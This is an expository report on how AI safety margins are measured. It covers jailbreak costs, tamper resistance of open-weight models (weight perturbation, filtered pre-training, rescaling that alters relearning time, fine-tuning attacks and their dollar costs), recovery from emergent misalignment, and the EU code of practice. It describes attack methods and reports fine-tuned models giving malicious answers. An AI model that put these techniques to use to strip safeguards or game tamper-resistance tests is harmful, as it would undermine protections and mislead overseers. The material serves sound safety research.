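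Jailbreaks appear to leave a model's abilities largely intact. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on a benchmark of cyber tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak initially succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and on none after further fixes. Developers would therefore be unwise to rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse, at least for tasks the model can carry out itself. Whether someone could make a weapon from written instructions also depends on their skill, materials and time.

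An attacker can also choose which model to attack. If several models can give the same dangerous help, an attacker needs only the time and money to break the weakest one, as in the weakest-part rule for reactors. A higher margin on one model protects the public only where the others are less capable or equally hard to break. UK AISI still sees value in strong safeguards on the most capable models. These can delay when a new capability becomes cheap and widely available to criminals, which gives defenders time to prepare.

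## Open-weight models: how much change to the weights removes safe behaviour

An attacker who has removed an open-weight model's tendency to refuse no longer needs a jailbreak. Researchers have measured the safety margins of open-weight models by how large a change to the weights removes safe behaviour, and by how much further training restores a harmful ability.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, changed the weights of four open models at random and checked whether the models still refused harmful requests. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own weights. For each layer i, they drew a random direction d_i and scaled it to the size of the layer's weights θ_i:

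changed weights = θ_i + α × ‖θ_i‖ × d_i / ‖d_i‖

Here ‖θ_i‖ is the L2 norm of the layer's weights. With α = 0.1, every layer changes by 10% of its norm. A negative α reverses the direction of the change. The researchers sent the model 80 harmful requests at each of about 20 values of α between −0.5 and 0.5.

Small changes to the weights made almost no difference to the attack success rate, but beyond a certain size of change, the rate rose almost vertically. Peng and colleagues call the region where the model stays safe the safety basin. The weights stay changed within this region, whereas a system in a basin of attraction returns to a stable state after it is disturbed.

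General ability declined more gradually. At α = −0.25 along one direction, a Llama 2 model still solved a simple sum but began writing a guide to creating computer viruses. At α = +0.25, it refused to write the guide but failed to solve the sum. It produced gibberish at both ends of the range.

The researchers counted an answer as harmful unless it contained a phrase typical of refusals, so gibberish was counted as harmful too. Part of the high attack success rate at the ends of the range therefore comes from models too damaged to give coherent answers. The steep edge still seems to be real, because scoring the answers with a language model trained to recognise harmful content gave a similar basin, and the Llama 2 model stayed fluent up to an α of about 0.4.

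### What the VISAGE score averages

Peng and colleagues summarise the basin in a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of [100 − attack success rate at α], for α spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, using only points where the rate is below 100%

The score, described as an average depth, is a mean over three random directions. Depth is how far the attack success rate is below 100%. Three hypothetical models illustrate why the score is not a distance to failure. Each has an attack success rate of 0% inside its basin and 100% outside.

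| Safe range of α | Distance to failure | VISAGE | Average if failed points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 20 |
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 100 | 60 |
| −0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 60 |

All three models get a perfect score because the formula drops the points where every request succeeds. Real basins have slightly sloping edges, so their width affects the score somewhat, but only indirectly. If the failed points counted, the average would resemble basin stability and would also depend on the chosen range. It would still be the same for the second and third models, although one fails after a third as much change as the other. Lopsided basins do occur, as in the Llama 2 model above, which complied at −0.25 but refused at +0.25.

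The four real models scored as follows. The attack success rates come from giving the unchanged models a longer list of 520 requests.

| Model | Attack success rate | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38% | 90.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.19% | 85.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 1.15% | 82.0 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 2.5% | 77.4 |

Peng and colleagues point out that the attack success rates are close together, whereas VISAGE separates the models. But both measures rank the models in almost the same order. Only the two Llama models swap places, and their attack success rates differ by a single request, with two successes for one model and one for the other. Four models are too few to show whether VISAGE adds information about which model is safer.

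The score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. Without one, Mistral's score falls to 64.9 and Vicuna's to 73.6, which reverses their ranking. An older version of Mistral falls from 74.1 to 20.8. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can delete the system prompt, so a score measured with it may overstate the safety margin.

Peng and colleagues propose VISAGE as a measure of the risk from fine-tuning, but they tested this on only two of the models. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85.2% of harmful requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. After a hundred examples, the figures were 95.4% and 96.7%. Llama 2, which had the higher VISAGE score, did slightly better each time, but chance alone would put two models in the right order half the time. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026)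 describes the finding as showing that models with higher scores need more harmful data to break, but the results cannot show this because both models had already broken after ten examples, the smallest amount tested.

### Why random changes may not predict fine-tuning

VISAGE can reveal differences that a test of the unchanged model misses. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on ordinary instructions and compared methods of keeping it safe. The model gave harmful responses to 3.4% of requests with SaLoRA, an existing method, and to 1.5% with their own method. The VISAGE scores were much further apart, at 32.1 for SaLoRA and 56.1 for their method. Fine-tuning with no protection gave 24.7% harmful responses and a score of 21.1.

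Tolerance of random changes is useful in itself because some changes to weights resemble random noise. For example, users often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it fits on a smaller computer. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that both rounding and added noise raised the attack success rate of Llama 3 8B, which had the highest VISAGE score of the four models.

Unlike a random change, each step of fine-tuning changes the weights in the direction that most improves performance on the training examples. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a random direction is almost at right angles to the path of fine-tuning, so to plot that path they had to use the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. If the failure boundary were flat, a random change to 7 billion weights would have to be about 84,000 times as long as the smallest change that crosses it, by the same geometry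 as for image classifiers.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of changing a model's weights in random and worst-case directions. Larger models tolerated larger random changes, but performance always fell sharply in the worst-case direction, and adversarial fine-tuning moved the weights in almost exactly that direction. They also prove that the size of the basin limits how much damage any fine-tuning can do. A test with random changes therefore gives some information about adversarial fine-tuning, but the guaranteed margin may be far smaller than the basin's apparent width.

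Other researchers have plotted the basin along directions that matter for training. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the basin is wide along the line from a model's weights before safety training to its weights afterwards, and narrow in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. The paper describes the basin by the largest change in each direction that keeps harmfulness below a threshold, which gives a distance to failure, but only along the directions tested. *LoX* (2025) used the directions of harmless fine-tuning, on general instructions and on school mathematics, and found that the safe region was a narrow valley, so a user with no bad intentions could push the model out of it.

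### Relearning time and filtered training data

Relearning time is the amount of further training needed to bring back a harmful ability that developers had removed or suppressed. Measuring it does not require choosing a direction in which to change the weights, because the training determines how they change. Papers on tampering often call the ability's return "recovery", but here a slow recovery is the safe outcome. For a model that has learned to misbehave, the relevant measure is how fast good behaviour returns.

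Most defences suppress dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it, and attackers can usually restore it with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried instead to prevent models from learning it. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

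The filter used a list of terms drawn from 24,453 scientific documents. It kept every document that contained fewer than two of these terms, and over 90% of documents met that condition. In the milder version, a small language model then reviewed part of the rest and restored harmless documents. The strong version removed every document with two or more of the terms, including much harmless biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

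O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and scored each answer separately to keep the model from comparing the options. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models scored no better than chance, and their general abilities were intact.

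The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. They report that the models substantially resisted relearning the removed knowledge over 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as earlier defences withstood. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

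The attack ran for 10,000 steps, and the researchers do not give a point at which a filtered model failed. The result is therefore a lower bound, and only for the attacks they tried. They write that other attacks would probably extract more.

A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats, without relearning the material, when the prompt contained the relevant passage. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who has already found the right document may gain little from the model, so this weakness may matter less in practice than in the test.

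### The same outputs with a different relearning time

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argued in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that measured tamper resistance depends on how the weights are written down. They used two of the published *Deep Ignorance* models, one unfiltered and one with the strong filter.

Rosati and colleagues' method relies on how a language model relates words to each other. Each layer computes lists of numbers called queries and keys, then multiplies queries by keys. The queries and keys affect the output only through these products. Multiplying all the weights that produce queries by a number and dividing those that produce keys by the same number leaves the products, and therefore the model's answers, unchanged. This rescaling takes one pass through the weights and needs no training or data. They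 confirmed that the outputs before and after rescaling agreed to within rounding error.

The researchers then trained each model on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions and held back another 100 for testing. Each run had 293 updates of four questions each. They ran each version three times, with the questions in a different order each time.

| Model | Weights | Median updates to reach 60% on the training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-back questions |
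|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | As released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | Rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | As released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | Rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The filtered model, as released, had a longer relearning time than the unfiltered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model made its relearning time longer than the filtered model's, even though it had been trained on all the biology that the filter removed from the other model's training. The rescaled model would therefore count as the safer of the two by this measure, but an attacker could undo the rescaling in one pass.

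A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Its output is a × b, and training should raise the output from 1 to 2. Plain gradient descent, the simplest training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output:

new a = a + s × (2 − ab) × b

new b = b + s × (2 − ab) × a

The step size s is 0.001 here.

| Starting weights | Starting output | Output after one step | Steps to reach 1.9 |
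|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 1.002 | about 735 |
| a = 10, b = 0.1 | 1 | 1.100 | 22 |

The two models give the same output at the start, but the second learns much faster. Because a is large in the second model, each step changes b a lot, and the output multiplies that change by a again. The output moves by about s × (2 − ab) × (a² + b²) per step, and a² + b² is 2 for the first model and 100 for the second.

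The same example shows why VISAGE is less exposed to this problem. Adding 0.05 to both weights gives an output of 1.10 in the first model and 1.51 in the second, but increasing both weights by 10% gives 1.21 in either model. VISAGE makes random changes in proportion to each layer's size, so multiplying one set of weights and dividing another by the same number doesn't affect the score, as long as the tester scales the changes to each set separately. The score can still change if someone enlarges some rows within one set of weights and shrinks the matching rows in the other, even though this leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

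A count of training steps doesn't correct for how the weights are scaled, which affects the length of each step. Rosati and colleagues conclude that a guaranteed minimum relearning time has to hold for whichever version of the model relearns fastest, among those an attacker can easily produce. A tester could approximate this by trying several rescalings and step sizes and reporting the shortest relearning time.

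### How far the rescaling result reaches

The result is convincing evidence that models with equal outputs can have different relearning times, but it is weaker evidence against *Deep Ignorance*. Rosati and colleagues write that the earlier resistance results are "simply artifacts" of how the weights were written, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion they give elsewhere, which is limited to their own runs and budget.

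Small differences are uncertain because each version had only three runs, with a reading every 25 updates. The released unfiltered model reached 60% after 100 or 125 updates and the released filtered model after 150 or 175, so the gap between them is only a few readings wide. The slowed model took 225 or 250 updates in every run, which is a clear difference. The accuracy figures on held-back questions are less precise, because 100 questions give a standard error of about five percentage points.

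The attack also differed from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific text, with about 30,000 tokens per step, for up to 10,000 steps. Rosati and colleagues trained on exam questions with answers, four at a time, for 293 steps. Filtering might have a large effect on learning from text even if it has little effect on learning from exam questions. Rescaling slowed the unfiltered model by a factor of 1.8, which alone would not explain a tenfold advantage over earlier defences.

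Most importantly, the unfiltered model was never tested after being rescaled to learn faster. The released unfiltered model and the sped-up filtered model both took 125 updates, but rescaling might have sped up the unfiltered model too. By Rosati and colleagues' own standard, the fair comparison is between the two models at their fastest, and filtering may still give an advantage in that comparison.

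All four versions used plain gradient descent with the same step size. An attacker would normally try several step sizes, and in one of the paper's smaller experiments, doing so removed the slowdown completely. But in another, the researchers used the best of three step sizes for BERT-Tiny, a small language model, both before and after rescaling, and rescaling still cut its relearning time from 280 steps to 25, although that comparison rests on a single run.

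The paper's mathematical argument, which doesn't depend on these experiments, shows that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it in one step. Suppose an input x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is x, and the model's output is a × x with a = 0. The output is always zero, so it reveals nothing about the answer. One gradient step of size 1 changes a to 1, which makes every answer correct. A lack of information about a task therefore doesn't by itself guarantee slow relearning. A guarantee also needs an argument about how fast the attacker's training can progress.

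O'Brien and colleagues did not claim such a guarantee. They had already acknowledged in their paper that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of fine-tuning, and they based part of their case for filtering on how hard the training data would be to obtain.

### TamperBench

The number of steps an attack needs also depends on who runs it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers usually break the same kinds of defence within several hundred steps. Published margins for image classifiers also shrank when outsiders attacked the classifiers.

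Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test that makes such results comparable. They attacked 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning done for harmless purposes that accidentally weakens safeguards. For each combination of model and attack, a program tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. It ignored any setting that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. Without this limit, some attacks produced models that agreed to everything but were useless. One model's accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

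A grader rated the answers from 0 to 1 by whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. All 21 models, including the five with added defences, had a worst result above 0.74. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst result by 0.12, but even before any attack, the model with TAR scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 without it. In preliminary tests, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as the small ones.

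The main results show that every model's margin is smaller than the strongest attack in the test, but not by how much. In a second experiment, Hossain and colleagues weakened one attack by limiting it to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and adjusted a defence called Booster to resist it. On Qwen3-8B, Booster reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every defence tried. The failure point for Qwen3-8B with Booster is therefore somewhere between the two attacks. Testing several strengths in between would locate it.

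*TamperBench* covers defences that make a model refuse. Hossain and colleagues did not use it on models with filtered training data, but their software could be used to compare the two approaches. A search over 40 settings would test filtering more fairly than a single step size.

### Steps, computing time and dollars

Even a reliable step count would be hard to interpret, because some steps take much more computing time than others. According to *Token Buncher* (2025), attacks in the literature that update all of a model's weights (full fine-tuning) typically use at most 250 steps. Attacks that use LoRA, which trains only 1% to 2% as many weights, typically use 2,000 to 2,500 steps but take about the same total computing time. A defence that withstands 1,000 steps of LoRA may therefore be weaker than one that withstands 200 steps of full fine-tuning.

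Computing time is a better unit, but it makes the margins look small. Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more, and that a few thousand extra steps cost very little.

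For models that merely refuse, the margin also has a ceiling if the developer has published a version from before the model learned to follow instructions or refuse. An attacker can train that version to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse. *Token Buncher* puts this at 500 to 2,560 processor-hours, or roughly $1,500 to $7,700 at the same price. A defence that raised the cost of tampering above that level would add little protection, because the attacker could start from the earlier version instead. This ceiling doesn't apply to a filtered model, which lacks the knowledge as well as the refusals.

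For filtered models, the main cost may therefore be the data. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 to create the WMDP datasets and tests, and suggest that collecting good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Dangerous text may also be harder to obtain than the harmless substitute in their experiments. But they did not measure how the quality of such data affects relearning, and Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether data is a real obstacle. Like a jailbreak, a dataset has to be made only once, and if someone publishes it, later attackers pay only for computing time.

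## Retraining after misalignment: how quickly good behaviour returns

Attackers retrain open-weight models to bring back harmful abilities, and developers can use the same technique to bring back good behaviour. The recovery time is the amount of training this takes. It resembles a hospital's repair time more than a lake's return rate, because a model that has learned to misbehave keeps misbehaving until its developers notice and retrain it. Critical slowing down, which links slow recovery in lakes to a nearby tipping point, therefore gives no reason to expect that a model that is slow to retrain is near one.

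Developers who saved a copy of the weights from before the fault can restore that copy instead of retraining. Retraining matters when they have no clean copy, or when going back would discard useful training.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. In emergent misalignment, as this effect is called, training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly in many other situations.

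Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The team measures misalignment as the share of answers to 44 such questions that a grading model flags for malicious intent or for encouraging illegal or unethical acts.

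In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced this misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Where it occurred, it became detectable late in training, when models had learned on average 93% of the task of writing insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task after 8 of 40 steps and showed no sign of misalignment at that point. The number of steps before misalignment appears is a margin of safety, and a developer who tests often enough can stop training within it.

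### Recovery in 35 steps

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then retrained it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, or about 140 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Retraining on correct health advice instead of secure code lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

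Recovery was slower on a broader set of behaviours, including making up facts and writing insecure code. All of them improved during the retraining, but some had not fully returned to their baseline after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice mainly suppressed the spread of the misalignment and left more of the original fault in place.

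Wang and colleagues also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. One of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the activations of the normal GPT-4o made its answers malicious, and subtracting it from those of misaligned versions improved their answers. Training on insecure code had raised the feature's activity. Retraining on health advice brought the misalignment score almost back to zero, but lowered the feature's activity only part of the way to its original level.

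Other evidence suggests that internal states of this kind cause the bad behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers blocked a small set of directions in a model's activations throughout the harmful fine-tuning, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. They acknowledge that a general improvement in the model's behaviour could produce the same result. The experiment does not show how much harm such a state can do if a small part of it remains after retraining.

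### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

A model can pass the usual questions after retraining and still misbehave in situations that resemble the original bad training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. They trained three copies for each amount and asked each copy eight standard questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times. They did this without a system prompt and with one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. This prompt is harmless, and GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers when it was used.

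After training on 10,000 benign examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, it still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

The effect was small. With the coding prompt, an average of 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. If the researchers kept every answer, that is about 10 misaligned answers in 2,400, compared with about one. Even if all ten came from the same two questions, the rate on those questions would be below 2%. But the same pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1, with a different set of benign data, and in DeepSeek-V3.1, which still gave misaligned answers with the coding prompt after about 43,000 benign examples.

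The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed the insecure code with benign conversation from the start:

| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to the standard questions | Misaligned answers with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversation, mixed | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversation, mixed | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

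All three versions look almost equally good on the standard questions. Testing with the coding prompt shows that later retraining removed nearly all of the misalignment, while mixing only hid it.

Training on a mix with only 5% insecure code still produced some misalignment when the model was given a coding prompt. Wang and colleagues had found that the toxic persona feature became more active at the same share of bad data, although their misalignment score was still zero. The two teams used different benign data, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the feature's activity may have reflected misalignment that the standard questions missed.

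The eight questions are useful for detecting emergent misalignment but exaggerate how common it is. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original researchers selected them afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. The misalignment rate was 20% on these questions but only 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. A recovery time, like a basin size, applies only to a stated set of prompts, and nobody can test a model in every context.

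### Recovery that depended on the length of the answers

The speed of recovery can also depend on superficial features of the retraining data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated bad and good training on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights. They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. In one experiment they trained the model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, and at regular intervals asked it the eight standard questions 50 times each.

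The model recovered within 40 safe examples. It then stayed aligned through the second round of risky answers, as if the recovery had made it immune. But Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written, were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of risky answers misaligned the model again.

The paper is less clear about the speed of recovery. Its summary states that rapid recovery largely disappeared once the lengths matched, but the results still describe a trend of realignment and put more weight on the model's renewed vulnerability. The apparent immunity was therefore an artefact of the data, and the near-instant recovery may have been too. Rao and colleagues do not establish why length matters, but it may be because longer answers contain more text to learn from, so 40 long examples amount to more training than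 40 short ones.

They worked mainly with one model and one subject, though they saw similar trends with medical advice. Still, their result is a reason not to treat OpenAI's 35 steps as a property of GPT-4o alone. OpenAI retrained the model on a particular set of secure code, and other data could give a different number.

Earlier researchers had linked the onset of misalignment to an internal sign, a sudden turn in the direction in which training changes the weights. Rao and colleagues also looked for these turns, but found that they did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour. An internal measure therefore needs its own evidence that it is connected to behaviour, such as the experiments in which adding or subtracting the toxic persona feature changed GPT-4o's answers.

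### Elasticity and resilient bad states

Pre-training is the first stage of a language model's training, on a very large body of text. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that further training tends to move a model back towards its pre-trained behaviour. They call this tendency elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the stiffer spring stretches less. The size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness:

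size of dataset 1 × shift away from dataset 1 = size of dataset 2 × shift away from dataset 2

The shift is the change in how far the model's predictions differ from the dataset, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the pre-training data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, a little further training on other data disturbs the safety behaviour 10,000 times as much as the pre-trained behaviour. The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation, so the exact proportion is less reliable than the conclusion that behaviour learned from the smaller dataset is disturbed more.

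To test for the effect, researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but their safety declined faster and they ended up less safe. The decline slowed once a model was close to its pre-trained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

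In all 27 comparisons, training a later version of a model on an earlier version's answers gave a lower error than the reverse. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The error also depends on how predictable the target answers are, so this consistent result is weaker evidence than it appears.

A bad state can therefore be resilient too, as the murky state of Lake Veluwe was. If a model's pre-trained behaviour is harmful, safety training is the disturbance, and elasticity undoes that training.

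Elasticity could also explain why recovery took only 35 steps. The insecure code was a small, recent addition to GPT-4o's extensive earlier training, so retraining probably moved the model back towards behaviour that was already well established. If so, the fast recovery indicates that the misalignment was shallow, but it is little evidence of how well the good behaviour would withstand the next disturbance. A fault that a model acquired during pre-training might take far longer to remove. Wang and colleagues write that their result covers only this specific type of misalignment.

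### Faster relapse at the same score

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested how recovered models respond to more harmful training. They trained three open models with 2 to 8 billion weights on harmful advice and then on correct advice. The misalignment disappeared within a few steps, however long the harmful training had lasted. They then resumed the harmful training on versions whose misalignment rate was within three percentage points of the original model's. The models relapsed faster if their first round of harmful training had been longer.

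Their theory explains how two models with the same score can differ in this way. Let S be the share of a model's answers that are good. Then

probability of an answer = S × (its share among good answers) + (1 − S) × (its share among bad answers)

For a good answer the second term is zero, and for a bad answer the first is. A test score measures only S. Training can change which bad answers are the most common without changing S at all. In the simplest case, answers consist of one word and the harmful training repeats a single bad answer b. This training then pushes S down at a rate proportional to

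S(1 − S) × (share of b among the bad answers)

Suppose two models both give good answers 99% of the time, but b makes up 1% of the bad answers in the first and 50% in the second. By this formula, the training pushes S down 50 times as fast in the second model, although both started with the same score.

Huang and colleagues found such a trace in Gemma-2-2B, the 2-billion-weight model. After recovery, all 12 versions they tested still assigned a higher probability to the harmful advice than the original model did. In one of the versions with the longest harmful training, the average log-probability per token was −2.140, compared with −2.318 originally. Tokens of the harmful advice were therefore about 20% more probable on average than before, although the misalignment rate had returned to its starting level.

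The starting rates differed by up to three points, which could explain part of the faster relapse. But the same pattern appeared when Huang and colleagues trained models to be safe, then unsafe, then safe again, with starting rates that matched to within half a point. The theory assumes limited training data and fairly stable learning behaviour, and they do not know whether it holds for the largest models.

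A repair may last longer when its training data is more varied. In another experiment, the team taught two models to refuse harmful requests, using either one fixed sentence or refusals in ten styles. Models trained on the fixed sentence lost their safe behaviour faster, even when the later training consisted of harmless general instructions.

Huang and colleagues advise developers not to judge a retrained model by its behaviour alone. A developer could test the repair by taking a copy of the model and a model that was never misaligned, and training both on a little of the original bad data with the same settings. If the repaired model becomes misaligned sooner, it has a smaller margin against that kind of training than the other model, even though its score has recovered.

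## The EU code of practice: safety margins as a duty on developers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a duty to measure safety margins, though no law requires developers to measure how easily a retrained model relapses. A company that signs the code's safety chapter commits to including a safety margin whenever it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, and to describing that margin to the regulator. The company chooses what to measure and how much margin is enough.

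### Who the code covers

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are the most capable models, which could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) gives the cut-off as more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, which covered every leading model at the time.

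Article 55 of the Act states the duties in general terms. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns them into ten commitments, each with detailed measures. Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it may shape what other countries expect of AI developers. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55, but it can do so by other means, without using the term "safety margin". Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the code's own text.

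### What Measure 4.1 requires

Every signatory must examine at least four risks: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The signatory defines risk tiers for each one, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

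The company then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. In doing so it has to include a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk and allows for these possibilities:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The tests may have under-elicited the model, which means that the testers failed to bring out everything it can do. The company also has to consider how accurate similar assessments were in the past.
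- Someone may get around the safeguards or switch them off.

This margin is an allowance for the unknown, as in the safety benchmark review by Yu and colleagues, rather than a measured distance to failure. Its size matters a great deal. In a hypothetical case, two companies each set a risk tier at 50% on a test of cyberattack skills, and each has a model that scores 30%.

| | Company A | Company B |
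|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 30% | 30% |
| Allowance for later improvements | 8 points | 15 points |
| Allowance for under-elicitation | 6 points | 10 points |
| Score with allowances | 44% | 55% |
| Result | Below the tier | Treated as having reached the tier |

Both companies could defend their allowances under Measure 4.1, which contains no unit, formula or minimum for judging between them. The glossary has no entry for "safety margin", and it defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose". By contrast, the US regulator sets both the confidence level and the required ratio for a reactor's seismic margin.

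The table leaves out defeated safeguards because they can't be expressed in points on a skills test. Safeguards don't change what a model can do, only how hard it is for someone to misuse it. Measure 4.1 therefore uses "safety margin" to mean both how far a model's abilities are below a dangerous level and how much effort it takes to defeat its safeguards. Weak safeguards do little harm while a model's abilities are far below that level, but once they are above it, the safeguards are the only margin left.

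A company could in principle combine the two by estimating the probability of harm. The code allows this but also accepts a verbal rating such as "moderate", and nobody can calculate how far "moderate" is from "unacceptable".

### Where the code is more specific

The code does specify the attacker's resources for one kind of attack, the theft of a model's weights. Signatories have to protect against several kinds of thief, including outside groups without state backing. The glossary describes such a group as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Safeguards against misuse only have to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or fine-tuning. The code could describe these attackers in a similar way, since testers already measure the time and cost of a jailbreak.

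Signatories also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. This estimate is in effect a margin measured in time, though the code does not call it one. It is a margin before the next tier, not before a disaster, because a company that reaches a tier can add the safeguards it has planned for it.

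The term "safety margin" appears again in a rule that lets a developer skip certain steps, such as publishing a summary of its report, if a new model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the full assessment. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the old model's, apart from negligible differences, and the developer has to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". Developers can use statistics to calculate this margin. Suppose the old model solves 40% of 500 tasks. If the two models' errors are independent, the new one has to score about 35% or less before the developer can be 95% confident that it is no better at such tasks. With 5,000 tasks, 38.4% is low enough, because more testing reduces the margin needed, as it did for the reactor pump.

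### Reporting and enforcement

Measure 7.2 requires a company that has signed the code to justify in a Model Report why a model's risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated". The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, the company must update the report. It must also normally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

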